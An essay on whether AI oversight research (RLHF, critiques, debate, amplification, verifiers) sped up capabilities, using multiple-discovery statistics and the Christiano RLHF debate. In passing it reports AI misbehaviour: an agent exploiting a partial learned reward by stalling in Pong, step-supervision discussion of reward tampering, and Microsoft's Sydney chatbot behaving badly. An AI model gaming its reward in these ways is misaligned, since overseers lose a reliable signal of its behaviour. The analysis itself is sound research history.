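Several methods for building verifiers appeared twice within months, from teams that had apparently not read each other's work. This suggests that if one team had done nothing, the other would have supplied the method almost as soon. Sociologists of science have made this kind of argument about inventions for a century. The time between the two teams' results is some evidence of how much later the method would have appeared without the first team, but a single gap is very weak evidence, and the gaps that people notice are not a representative sample.

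### A century of lists

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. In most cases the rivals finished within the same decade, according to Writing for Your Life's *A collection of existing parts*. Others have added to the list since. In an essay excerpted by (Roughly) Daily (2025), Brian Potter gives the example of the telephone, for which Alexander Graham Bell filed his patent on 14 February 1876, a few hours ahead of his competitor Elisha Gray.

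Robert Merton called independent discoveries of the same thing "multiples" and built a theory on them. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough researchers are paying attention to the problem. In a 1961 paper quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a blog post about his work, he made the stronger claim that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", including the "singletons" that only one person is known to have made.

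Merton thought of a singleton as a multiple that somebody forestalled by finishing first. One of his more plausible arguments, according to the historian John Hedley Brooke, was that scientists worry a great deal about being first, which suggests that they have rivals. But if every singleton counts as a forestalled multiple, no historical record could be evidence against the theory. Merton himself called the hypothesis "apparently incorrigible" (quoted in Whitty 2014, *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*).

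Discoveries that stayed secret are better evidence, because a secret result affects other scientists in much the same way as one that nobody found. Many of Henry Cavendish's results were still unknown to others when he died. Other scientists eventually made the same discoveries without his help, though this doesn't show that they made them soon.

### The same discovery or a similar one

Bikard, who studies innovation, recalls in INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist* that critics "pilloried" Ogburn and Thomas for being imprecise about what counts as the same idea. Whitty quotes the historian Thomas Kuhn, who wrote that a well-known example, the conservation of energy, was "not really the simultaneous discovery" it appeared to be. In Kuhn's view, the parts of the theory appeared rapidly and in no order, and scientists soon assembled them. If the supposed rivals each had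 a different part, losing one of them could have delayed all the others.

Bikard's own method identified 10,927 pairs of papers that later authors repeatedly cite side by side, as if for one discovery. Each pair comes with four measures of similarity: how often others cite the two together, how alike their texts are, how many months separate them, and whether a journal printed them back to back. Users choose how similar two papers must be to count as twins.

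Whether one discovery can substitute for another depends on what the discovery was for. Labels from sampled continuations may be a good substitute for human step labels if a team wants higher maths scores, but not if an overseer wants people to judge each step on its merits, even if the two methods appeared at nearly the same time.

### How often researchers have a rival

A list of cases can't show how common independent discovery is, because it leaves out discoveries made only once. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that count both kinds.

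| Evidence | Share with an independent rival |
| --- | --- |
| Survey of 1,947 academics, 1966 | About 2.5% of projects |
| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | 2.9% |
| New technical terms in evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | 5.6% |
| US patents, official disputes over who invented first, 1998–2014 | 0.02% |

In the survey, 1.2% of academics said that somebody had already beaten them to the result of their current project. Clancy roughly doubled this figure, assuming that the average project was half finished. Over their whole careers, 63% had been beaten at least once. The 5.6% figure is probably too high because it includes authors who introduced the same term in several papers of their own. The protein figure is the most reliable because biologists deposit their structures in a confidential database before publication, so the database records both teams' work even if one publishes first.

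The patent figure depends heavily on what one counts. Official disputes are very rare. But Clancy also looked at how often existing patents blocked later applications, and estimated that inventors might reinvent up to 8% of patented inventions within a decade.

If the chance that somebody else publishes an idea stays constant at 2–3% a year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody will within 20 years, so most research looks far from inevitable. But Clancy also concludes that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people already know will be big, which attract more competitors. A method that could raise scores on a popular benchmark is probably closer to those ideas than to the average paper.

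Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, also found large differences between ideas. They took 12,564 influential papers that had displaced an earlier work in later citations, and treated papers that displaced the same work as multiples. If every discovery had the same expected number of independent discoverers, the actual numbers would follow a Poisson distribution, as Merton's theory assumed. Instead, the distribution had a long tail, with a few discoveries made many times. They got the same result from Merton's 264 cases and from a list of 1,434 that another researcher compiled.

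One citation study concludes that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right conditions, but its measure doesn't establish that the discoveries were independent. For example, it credits the structure of DNA to Watson and Crick and separately to Franklin and Gosling, although Watson and Crick had used X-ray data from Franklin's laboratory. Another citation study, *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025), counts several papers by the same authors as a simultaneous breakthrough if together they represent one advance. Such papers don't show whether anyone else would have made the advance.

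### From a gap to a delay

A simple model shows how much one can learn from the gap between two teams. Suppose that everyone except the first team would, between them, reach the result at a constant rate λ. The chance that none of them has it after a time t is

e^(−λt),

and the average wait is 1/λ. If λ is 2 per year, removing the first team delays the result by six months on average. Rates add up, so one rival who would take six months on average is equivalent to ten who would each take five years.

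If the rivals' success rate is a constant λ, their expected wait doesn't depend on how long they have already been trying. So when the first team finishes, the next is still 1/λ away on average. The gap between the two is a single random draw from the waiting times, and it can be used to estimate the delay that removing the first team would have caused.

A single gap between two inventions gives a poor estimate of the mean delay. The two 2021 papers on learned verifiers for maths appeared about 50 days apart. A 95% interval excludes any mean delay that would produce a gap this long or longer, or this short or shorter, less than 2.5% of the time. It runs from about 14 days to 5.4 years. The gap is therefore consistent with the first team's absence delaying the work very little or by about five years.

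More pairs narrow the interval. If five gaps average 120 days, they total 600 days. Dividing twice that total by 20.48 and by 3.247, cut-off values of the chi-squared distribution with ten degrees of freedom, gives an interval of about 59 to 370 days. These five gaps are invented, and the calculation assumes that all five results had the same λ, which the long tail in the citation data makes doubtful. Both intervals illustrate how little a few dates can show, even if every assumption of the model holds.

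### Close pairs are easy to find

The assumptions mostly don't hold, beginning with how people choose their examples. People remember Bell and Gray because the gap between their patent filings was so small. Suppose Bell beat Gray to the patent office by three hours. The same formula then gives an interval that ends at five days, as if the world would have had the telephone within a week without Bell.

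Collecting only near-simultaneous discoveries leaves out long gaps between a discovery and its rediscovery. For example, semiregular tilings cover a plane with two or more kinds of regular polygon in the same arrangement at every corner. Kepler published a classification of them in 1619, and Whitty lists rediscoveries in 1887, 1905 and 1907. Such a collection would include the two-year gap between the last two rediscoveries but omit the 268 years between Kepler's classification and the first.

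The damage is easy to calculate. Suppose a collector records a pair only if the second team finishes within 180 days of the first.

| True mean delay | Share of second teams that finish within 180 days | Average gap in the collection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 86% | 62 days |
| 1 year | 39% | 83 days |
| 3 years | 15% | 88 days |
| 10 years | 5% | 89 days |

The average gap barely changes whether the true delay is one year or ten. The middle column is the informative one, but a collection of close pairs doesn't provide those figures. Estimating them would require choosing a list of methods without regard to whether each had a close rival, and then searching for rivals to each.

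Pre-emption has the opposite effect, because it hides other teams that were working on the same idea. A team that reads about its idea in another team's paper may drop the project, or cite the paper and present its own work as an extension. Clancy points out that the people most able to rediscover a result are also the most likely to hear of it first. In machine learning, where researchers post papers online as soon as they are written, only a team that had nearly finished is likely to publish an independent version. So the lack of a second paper is weak evidence that nobody else was close.

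Publication dates can also mislead. Takakazu Seki's work on the Bernoulli numbers was published in Japan in 1712, and Jacob Bernoulli's in Switzerland in 1713. Both men had already died, so we can't tell from the one-year gap who found the numbers first. The Hex and AlphaGo Zero papers came out in the opposite order to their submission.

### Rivals who depend on each other

The model treats the rivals' rate as independent of the first team, but rivals often build on the same work. In 2013 Yitang Zhang and James Maynard made independent advances on the gaps between prime numbers. Whitty traces both to an "unlocking idea", a breakthrough by three other mathematicians in 2005 that ended a stalemate of almost twenty years. Maynard's advance would still have come that year without Zhang, but both advances might have come much later without the 2005 breakthrough.

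A short gap therefore measures only how replaceable the last step was. The teams that trained verifiers and rerankers in the 2020s shared pretrained models, benchmarks such as GSM8K and MATH, and sometimes staff. Suppose a rival needs six months to finish a method but relies on a dataset that the first team released and that others would have needed a year to build. Removing the first team's paper on the method would delay the method by six months, while removing the team would delay it by eighteen if the rival can't start without the data. Removing all oversight research could delay it further, so anyone making a claim about counterfactual impact needs to specify what is being removed.

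Wars have occasionally separated researchers for long enough to show how much they depend on each other. During the First World War, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late. Citations to the other side's papers fell by 85% as a share of the total, and Clancy describes evidence that the two sides' topics drifted further apart each year. The Cold War had a similar effect on mathematics. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis spent 20 years stuck on a problem that nobody he asked in America could solve, then learned that Soviet mathematicians had worked extensively on such problems. Able groups don't automatically produce the same results, so when two of them do so within weeks, part of the reason may be that they were reading the same papers.

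### The dispute over human feedback

The best-known argument about the counterfactual effect of safety research concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare a model's outputs, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the original model is trained to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Researchers worried about AI safety did much of the early work at OpenAI, which later used the method to train ChatGPT. After ChatGPT was released in November 2022 and became very successful, critics argued that safety researchers had sped up the development of the systems they feared.

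In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) defended the work he did on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. Before 2017, he wrote, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they had no interest in the deeper problems that would remain if it worked. More ambitious oversight methods, such as debate, also need a reward learned from an expensive overseer, so somebody had to build the simpler method, RLHF, first.

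He thought the harm was small because imitating good examples worked nearly as well as RLHF, and because the more commercially important the method became, the more certain it was that others would develop it. He later added a footnote with a "wild" guess that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years, bringing powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days.

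His main critic in the comments put the effect of ChatGPT alone at the equivalent of $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and credited most of that to RLHF. He denied that the method was bound to appear anyway. No other laboratory focused on capabilities had set up RLHF in the year and a half between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, he wrote, except Anthropic, which employed many of the same people. (The interval was really about two and a half years, which helps his argument.)

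If no independent team arrives in two and a half years, a mean delay of less than ten months is implausible under the exponential model, because a wait that long would then happen less than 5% of the time. But rivals could read OpenAI's papers during that time, and few companies had a language model good enough to be worth training with RLHF. Whitty suggests that mathematical results that require "big machinery" have fewer independent discoverers, because only a small circle of people can use it, and they tend to coordinate. Large language models were in a similar position in 2020. DeepMind trained its dialogue model Sparrow with RLHF before ChatGPT came out, but the Sparrow team included Geoffrey Irving, who had earlier led such work at OpenAI.

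The same difficulty came up when Christiano argued that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have used RLHF or something equally good in any case. The critic replied that Schulman was himself motivated by safety, and asked for examples of RLHF teams with no connection to safety. Both could be right, because Christiano was imagining OpenAI without his own early work, while the critic was imagining a field without safety researchers.

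### Did RLHF make ChatGPT?

They also disagreed about why ChatGPT succeeded. Christiano credited the free chat interface and the public's failure to notice how good language models had already become. He thought ordinary training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect to reinforcement learning against a reward model. He had seen only modest differences between two earlier OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, though only the second was trained with that kind of reinforcement learning.

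That comparison is flawed because, according to another commenter, OpenAI had trained the first model to imitate the outputs that human reviewers had rated highest. STaR uses the same filtered imitation, but with an answer key instead of people. Commenters disagreed about whether to call OpenAI's method reinforcement learning. If it counts as a form of RLHF, the comparison shows that two versions of RLHF were about equally good, not what OpenAI would have had without human ratings.

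The critic later pointed to Sydney, Microsoft's chatbot for its search engine Bing, which behaved much worse than ChatGPT. He accepted another user's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and concluded that RLHF could determine whether a product was viable. Someone replied that the cause was poor training, noting that Sydney repeated itself in a way that other models without RLHF did not. The two explanations are hard to separate with only one product and a guess about how Microsoft trained it.

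By the end of the exchange, the two were closer than they had seemed at first. Christiano estimated that cancelling the ChatGPT release would have delayed powerful AI by 1 to 4 weeks, and the critic estimated 8 to 16. Since the critic attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, his estimate implies that RLHF accounted for at least 4 to 8 weeks. That figure doesn't account for the chance that somebody else would have built it, which Christiano considered a huge correction. Christiano suggested asking how much investment had moved forward in time, and how far.

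### Sooner and in a different way

Another objection was that Christiano's work must have been neutral if people would have developed RLHF anyway. He replied that doing things "sooner and in a different way matters", and that by the same logic nobody who built larger language models had affected AI progress either. In his view, the main effect of most work in science and engineering is on timing.

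He is right about the logic. Calling a result inevitable means only that λ is greater than zero, so the wait could be a week or a century. Even Merton, who thought no individual was indispensable, held that a scientific genius does the work of many lesser scientists and so speeds up progress.

But an early start on a method can bring forward the research that builds on it by much more than it brings forward any product. As an invented example, suppose that from the start of 2017 rivals would have developed RLHF at a rate of 0.1 per year, that commercial demand raised the rate to 2 per year from the start of 2022, and that no product could have used the method before then. Without the early work, the method would arrive on average about 4.2 years after the start of 2017. There is a 61% chance that nobody would have it by the start of 2022, and the average wait from then would be six months,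 so the product would be delayed by only about 3.6 months on average. Christiano's defence has the same form. He wrote that OpenAI was working on RLHF before it was a big deal commercially, and that others would have done it later, when it mattered.

That defence works only if the extra years of research were useful. Christiano conceded that there is a good argument that they weren't. Most of the work meant to follow RLHF did poorly on models as weak as GPT-3 and began to work only later, so safety researchers could have left RLHF to others and spent the time on something that suited smaller models. He had expected debate and similar methods to show interesting results on models about a hundredth of the size they turned out to need.

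The critics' charge depends on more assumptions. RLHF must have been a large part of ChatGPT's success, substitutes must have been slow to arrive without safety researchers, and earlier success must have made a catastrophe more likely, for instance by starting a race between Google and Microsoft, as one critic feared. If any of these is false, most of the charge fails. Christiano disputed the last, arguing that holding back useful systems leads people to underestimate AI for longer and then invest faster once they realize what it can do, which would undo much of the delay.

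Suppose both sides agreed that, without safety researchers' work, ChatGPT would have arrived 3.6 months later. They could still disagree about whether that delay would have been good. Someone who thinks the world needed more time to prepare would have wanted the delay, and would blame safety researchers for preventing it. Someone who thinks ChatGPT alerted governments and the public to AI while there was still time to act would consider the delay harmful. Christiano leaned towards the second view, and called bringing such a wake-up forward by a week "plausibly positive".

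## Oversight methods set against their capability precedents

Capability researchers used some oversight methods for years before anyone proposed them for safety. In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) described an algorithm that learns from an expert's rankings. Almost five years later, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents on people's comparisons of short video clips. Other oversight methods appeared first in safety papers.

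Safety research used written critiques before capability research did. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to point out flaws in answers, including their own. Nine months later, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, used self-criticism to get better answers. Debate between AI systems also began as a safety proposal, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei published in May 2018. Five years later, Du and colleagues had copies of a language model debate to make their answers more accurate.

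In the table, a plus sign means that the safety-motivated work came first.

| Oversight method | First safety-motivated work | Nearest capability-motivated work | Gap in months | Citations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward models from human comparisons | Christiano and colleagues, June 2017 | Akrour and colleagues, August 2012 | −58 | Safety paper cites capability paper |
| Amplification | Christiano's post, October 2016 | Expert iteration in Hex, May 2017 | +7 | Christiano's 2018 follow-up cites the Hex paper |
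| Outcome verifiers | Uesato and colleagues, November 2022 | Cobbe and colleagues, October 2021 | −13 | Safety paper cites capability paper |
| Step supervision | Uesato and colleagues, November 2022 | DiVeRSe, June 2022 | −5 | Safety paper cites capability paper |
| Model-written critiques | Saunders and colleagues, June 2022 | Madaan and colleagues, March 2023 | +9 | Capability paper cites safety paper |
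| Debate between models | Irving and colleagues, May 2018 | Du and colleagues, May 2023 | +60 | Uncertain |

"Nearest" means nearest in method. For critiques, the closest rival by date was *Generating Sequences by Learning to Self-Correct* (Welleck, Lu and colleagues, 2022), which came about five months after the safety paper, but its system mostly corrected drafts without writing any criticism. The sign of the gap for step supervision is also debatable, because the gap changes from −5 to +2 if Ought's April 2022 argument for supervising process counts as the starting point.

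In four of the six rows, the later paper cites the earlier one, so those pairs are not multiple discoveries. The delay model applies only when rivals work separately, so it doesn't cover these pairs. We have to judge what the safety work added from the papers themselves and from how people used them.

### Learning from rankings before 2017

In TAMER, which Knox and Stone published in 2009, a person watches an agent and signals approval or disapproval, and the agent learns to predict those signals. Akrour and colleagues asked less of the teacher. They were thinking of swarm robotics, where an expert can see whether the swarm behaves well but can't write a reward for each robot or demonstrate what one robot should do. Their method repeats three steps.

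1. The robot demonstrates a policy.
2. The expert says whether this demonstration is better than the best one so far.
3. The program updates its model of the expert's preferences and chooses the next policy to demonstrate.

The program groups the robot's sensor and motor readings into a set of typical situations and describes each demonstration by u, the share of time spent in each. It scores a demonstration as w · u, the sum of these shares multiplied by learned weights. Every ranking adds a constraint,

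w · u(better) − w · u(worse) ≥ 1 − ξ,

where ξ is zero or more and measures how far the weights violate the ranking. Training looks for small weights with little violation. Suppose that a robot spends 70% of one demonstration moving freely and 30% stuck against a wall, and 40% and 60% of another, and the expert prefers the first. To satisfy this ranking fully, the weight for moving freely must exceed the weight for being stuck by at least 1 / 0.3, or about 3.3.

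APRIL's own advance was to choose the demonstrations whose rankings would be most useful. A couple of dozen rankings were enough for it to learn a competent policy for two small test problems, driving an underpowered car up a hill and planning a simulated cancer treatment.

Others were working on related methods. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012) learned from comparisons of trajectories, but a program made the comparisons in place of a person. Fürnkranz and colleagues ranked the actions available in each state by playing them out, which requires a way to compare results but no numerical reward. APRIL's stated aim, to train robots with a less expert teacher, had nothing to do with controlling powerful AI. Yet an expert who can judge behaviour but can't produce it is in much the same position as an overseer.

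### Taking human comparisons to deep learning

Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that their algorithm follows "the same basic approach" as two papers by Akrour's group, and that their way of asking for feedback closely follows Wilson's. They named scale as their key contribution.

They used a neural network to estimate the reward at each moment. A person watches two clips, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. If R₁ and R₂ are the clips' total estimated rewards, the predicted chance that the person picks the first is

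P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂).

Training makes people's actual choices as probable as possible. If R₁ is 2 and R₂ is 1, P is about 73%. The team assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers this prediction to 71% and caps predictions at 95%. Meanwhile, reinforcement learning trains the agent on the estimated reward, and people keep comparing clips of its latest behaviour.

On simulated robot tasks, training on 700 human comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward. Results on Atari games were mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. On the driving game Enduro, training on human feedback beat training on the true reward with a comparable algorithm, because people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars. On Qbert, the agent never got past the first level. A simulated robot also learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons in under an hour, though nobody had written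 a reward for backflips.

The 2017 team made this affordable by asking people to compare short clips, whereas Akrour's group had asked them to compare whole trajectories. The team collected about a hundred times as many comparisons with less than ten times as much human time. For an Atari game, it estimated that labour cost about $36 and computing about $25, so cheaper feedback could no longer save much.

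The team described the earlier work as relying on hand-coded features. This seems a little unfair to APRIL, which finds its features by grouping sensor readings automatically. But APRIL's score was still a simple weighted sum, and moving from toy problems to Atari was a real advance.

The 2017 paper also reported that when the team collected all its comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. The estimated reward had captured only part of the game. APRIL already used the remedy, which is to collect feedback on new behaviour in every round. The 2017 paper showed what can go wrong without it, on a system strong enough to exploit the gaps in the estimated reward.

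The paper gives both kinds of motive. It begins with the aim of using reinforcement learning on tasks that lack a well-specified reward, then cites concerns about misalignment, including those of Amodei and colleagues (2016). Christiano recalls in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that he considered using feedback from a program until Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him that real human feedback would be more convincing. He also tried the method on language models with Alec Radford in mid-2017, but the results did not look good enough to scale up.

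Later papers draw on both traditions. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), an alignment agenda, cites the 2017 paper and the formal framework of Fürnkranz and colleagues. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) still cites APRIL, Wilson's method and TAMER, while *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (2023) cites the 2017 paper and its successors for language models. By Christiano's account, his team at OpenAI refined the 2017 paper's method for language models until it seemed ready for production, and some members of the team then began applying it to products.

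### Critiques for human evaluators

Saunders and colleagues wanted to help people judge work that they can't easily check. The main task they studied was summarising one aspect of a text. In one example, the king in a story turns out to be a character in the video game Minecraft, but a model summarises the setting as a medieval kingdom. A useful critique points out that the setting is a video game, and the model can then add this to the summary.

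The team used human examples to train each model on several tasks together: writing an answer, giving a yes-or-no verdict on whether an answer has flaws, writing a critique, judging whether a critique is helpful, and revising an answer. People who saw a model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. When other people had written deliberately misleading summaries, evaluators who saw critiques found the planted flaw 50% more often.

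Critiques were less useful for improving answers. Larger models, unlike small ones, could use their own critiques to write better summaries, but this worked well only when the team generated several critiques and kept the best. Generating eight fresh answers and choosing the best took about as much computing and did about as well. Eight direct revisions, made without critiques, may have done better.

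The team also asked whether a model can detect flaws that it doesn't put into words. They compared two ways of choosing the better of two answers. The first uses the model's own yes-or-no verdict. In the second, the model critiques each answer, people judge how serious each valid critique is, and the answer with the less serious flaw is chosen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that verdicts pick the better answer 70% of the time and critiques 62%. The 8-point gap would suggest that the verdict depends partly on something the critiques leave out.

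The gap was positive for summaries and did not shrink as models grew, but it was negative for addition and for a reading comprehension test. The human ratings were also noisy, since evaluators agreed with one another only about 75% of the time. A developer who wants higher scores can use the verdict and ignore the critique, so the gap matters only to someone who needs to rely on the explanation.

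### Self-correction for better scores

Welleck and colleagues trained a second model, the corrector, to improve a generator's drafts. They generated many outputs for each problem, scored them, and paired worse outputs with better ones. Training used a pair more often if the improvement was large and the two texts were similar, so the corrector learned to make targeted repairs. On GSM8K, correcting every draft raised a small model's accuracy from 8.6% to 21.3%. Their stated purpose was to make outputs meet a task's requirements, which included less toxic text as well as correct programs and required keywords.

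Madaan and colleagues dropped the training. In Self-Refine, one model writes a draft, then criticises and revises it up to four times, guided by a few examples in its prompts. They compared this to how people revise an email or a piece of code. The results with GPT-4 varied widely.

| Task | First draft | After Self-Refine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dialogue replies | 25.4% | 74.6% |
| Sentences that must use many given words | 15.0% | 45.0% |
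| Making programs faster | 27.3% | 36.0% |
| School maths | 92.9% | 93.1% |

(The dialogue figures are shares of preferences, and the others measure success at the task.)

Maths hardly improved because the critic rarely found the errors. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of maths solutions, although only 74.8% of its first answers were right. Even if all its objections were to wrong answers, it missed at least three quarters of the wrong ones. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain rose to more than 5 points. The capability researchers also found the limits of self-critique and examined them carefully. Among the maths and code failures they checked by hand, bad feedback caused 94% and bad revisions caused only 6%.

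Self-Refine also claimed to be "the only method" in which a model criticises its own output so that the same model can improve it. Yet its comparison with earlier work includes Saunders and colleagues, whose models had done this the previous June. The novelty was doing it without human-written critiques. Saunders and colleagues had released a dataset with tens of thousands of critiques, revisions and ratings, but Self-Refine required no training data and so did not need it. DeepMind's paper on generative verifiers later cited the same project, and its method also did without human critiques. In both cases, the documented influence of Saunders and colleagues is through the idea and not the data.

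In *Reflexion*, also from March 2023, Shinn, Berman and colleagues applied written feedback to agents that retry a task. In one trial, an agent told to examine a mug with a desk lamp looks for the mug first and fails. It writes a note that it should have found the lamp first, reads the note before its next attempt, and succeeds. The system usually keeps one to three such notes.

Reflexion, which adds self-written tests and written reflections to GPT-4, solved 68% of 50 hard Rust programming problems, compared with 60% for GPT-4 alone. With tests but no reflections, it still solved 60%. With reflections but no tests, it solved only 52%, because it had no check on when to stop and kept changing programs that were already correct. On MBPP, a set of basic Python tasks, 16.3% of the programs that passed Reflexion's own tests were wrong, and Reflexion scored below GPT-4 alone.

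Shinn and colleagues cite Self-Refine but not the OpenAI critique paper. They do mention that people could monitor an agent's reflections for improper intent before it uses a tool, so a capability team had noticed an oversight use for its method. They did not test whether the reflections would reveal such intent.

Self-Refine and Reflexion remain part of capability research. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) presents Self-Refine as a way to improve answers by using more computation when the model runs, and *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) uses Reflexion with a memory of at most three notes.

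### Debate with and without a judge

In the 2018 proposal, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human judge decides which one won. In the example of the 300-page lease, one system claims that the lease forbids subletting and quotes a clause, and the other quotes an amendment that overrides the clause. The judge has to read two passages instead of the whole lease. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose, so systems trained to win will tend to tell the truth.

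Irving and colleagues tested only a toy version of debate, in which the task was classifying images of handwritten digits from a few pixels. Later experiments used people as debaters on film reviews, physics problems and reading comprehension, and Saunders and colleagues describe the results as generally mixed. These experiments tested whether the judge reaches the right answer when one side is trying to mislead. Some of the follow-up involved the same researchers, as Christiano and Irving helped write a 2020 progress report.

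In the 2023 method, several copies of a model answer a question, then read one another's answers and revise their own over a few rounds to agree on a correct answer. There is no human judge, and the copies aren't assigned sides. This is closer to majority voting than to a trial and, like voting, it is weak when all the copies share a misconception. An opponent rewarded for finding mistakes has a reason to look for them, though it will miss any it can't recognise.

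IBM's Project Debater, described in a 2021 paper, is another possible counterpart. It could rebut arguments, but it debated people, whereas the safety proposal needs two machines that check each other.

The 2018 and 2023 work also share a personal link. Christiano and colleagues thank Igor Mordatch, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, for reading a draft of their 2017 paper on human preferences. Christiano and Amodei, who both worked on that draft, co-wrote the debate proposal a year later. This doesn't show that the 2023 team took its idea from them, but it makes complete independence hard to assume. If the team did take it, they kept the exchange of arguments and dropped the part meant for oversight.

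### Amplification, outcome verifiers and step supervision

The record for the other three methods is already fairly clear.

| | Precedent | What the safety version changed | Data or code others used | Failures it studied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amplification | Imitating a slower, better decision procedure was an old idea | Removed the score, then tested a simplified version with a program in place of a person | None visible in the game papers | Losing alignment from one round to the next, mostly in theory |
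| Outcome verifiers | Rankers for maths by Shen and colleagues and by Cobbe and colleagues | Little, since Uesato and colleagues used them for comparison | GSM8K went from capability to safety research | Right answers with faulty reasoning |
| Step supervision | DiVeRSe's automatic labels | Scaled it up to about 800,000 human labels | PRM800K, which Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM used as a baseline | Tampering with rewards, by argument only |

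PRM800K is the clearest case of capability teams using data from an oversight project, though mainly for comparison.

### People who did both

Sorting papers by motive is hardest at OpenAI, where the same people often worked on both sides. William Saunders and colleagues thank John Schulman, Jacob Hilton and Karl Cobbe for comments on their critique paper, and all three had worked on the 2021 maths verifiers. Saunders and Jan Leike also co-wrote the Codex paper. According to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI in 2017 wanting to start with human feedback and then go beyond it with debate. The team he built to train language models on human feedback was therefore doing safety work that also produced a commercial method.

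Asking what a researcher would have done without an interest in safety is different from asking what would have happened without that researcher. Without that interest, Irving might have trained language models for some other reason, or worked on something unrelated. Christiano and his critic disagreed about this in Schulman's case. The critic thought Schulman would have dropped RLHF if someone had persuaded him that it made AI easier to sell. Christiano doubted it, because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

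Teams with no visible connection to alignment provide better evidence. Akrour's group worked at French public research institutes, Shen's at Peking University and Huawei, and most of the Self-Refine team at American universities and the Allen Institute for AI. What these teams built, and when, is a reasonable guide to what capability research would have produced without alignment research, though by 2023 they too were using models that OpenAI had trained with human feedback.

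### Redundant, hastened or distinctive

Amplification and critiques each need two verdicts, because capability researchers wanted one part of the method and not the other.

| Method | Verdict | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome verifiers | Probably redundant | High |
| Amplification where a score exists | Probably redundant | High |
| Revising answers by self-critique | Probably redundant | Moderate |
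| Reward models from human comparisons | Probably hastened | Moderate |
| Step supervision | Probably hastened | Low |
| Critiques that help human evaluators | Distinctive | Moderate |
| Debate before a human judge | Distinctive | Moderate |
| Amplification without a score | Distinctive | Moderate |

"Redundant" here means that capability research would have supplied the method at about the same time. The ranker from Peking University and Huawei suggests that outcome verifiers were redundant, since it came out a month before OpenAI's influential version. The best counterargument is that people with an interest in oversight helped write OpenAI's version. Amplification with a score also looks redundant, because AlphaGo Master was already beating professionals by early 2017, when Christiano was in contact with DeepMind. That contact is the best argument against redundancy in this case.

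The case that safety research made little difference is weaker for self-critique, because Self-Refine (Madaan and colleagues) cites the safety paper, which may have brought that work forward. But the method needs only a capable model and a good prompt, and revising a draft is an obvious thing to try. Welleck and colleagues were training a corrector within months of the safety paper, and Self-Refine also cites a 2022 story-writing system that used prompted feedback and revision.

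Christiano and colleagues placed their work on reward models in "a recent trend" of scaling up reward learning with deep networks, and another team had published experiments with real human feedback five months earlier. This suggests that the delay without their work would have been short, at least for games and robots. But the rankings literature had existed for years without anyone applying it to large systems, and no independent laboratory had an RLHF pipeline when ChatGPT came out, which suggests a longer delay. "Hastened" fits both sets of facts, though it is much less certain how long the delay would have been than that there would have been one.

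The strongest objection for step supervision is that DiVeRSe and Math-Shepherd came partly from the same laboratory, which might have continued this work without OpenAI's results. Confidence is low because a project revived by those results would look much like one that was continuing anyway.

Critiques written for human evaluators may not be distinctive to alignment research. Saunders and colleagues cite a 2020 project that produced short briefs to help people check facts faster and more accurately. Research on assisting evaluators therefore existed outside alignment, and someone in that field might have turned to critiques of AI output once chatbots were popular. That field seems less likely to have produced a measure of what a model detects but leaves out of its critique, since fact-checkers mainly care whether a claim is true.

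The doubt about debate and amplification without a score is whether they are valuable. Only safety researchers built them in the years when others could have. This may be because only safety researchers saw the need, or because the methods do not work well enough to be worth building. Debate's mixed results with human debaters and the small scale of the amplification experiments fit the second explanation. But both methods need far more capable models than Christiano had expected, so early results are a poor guide to how they would perform now.
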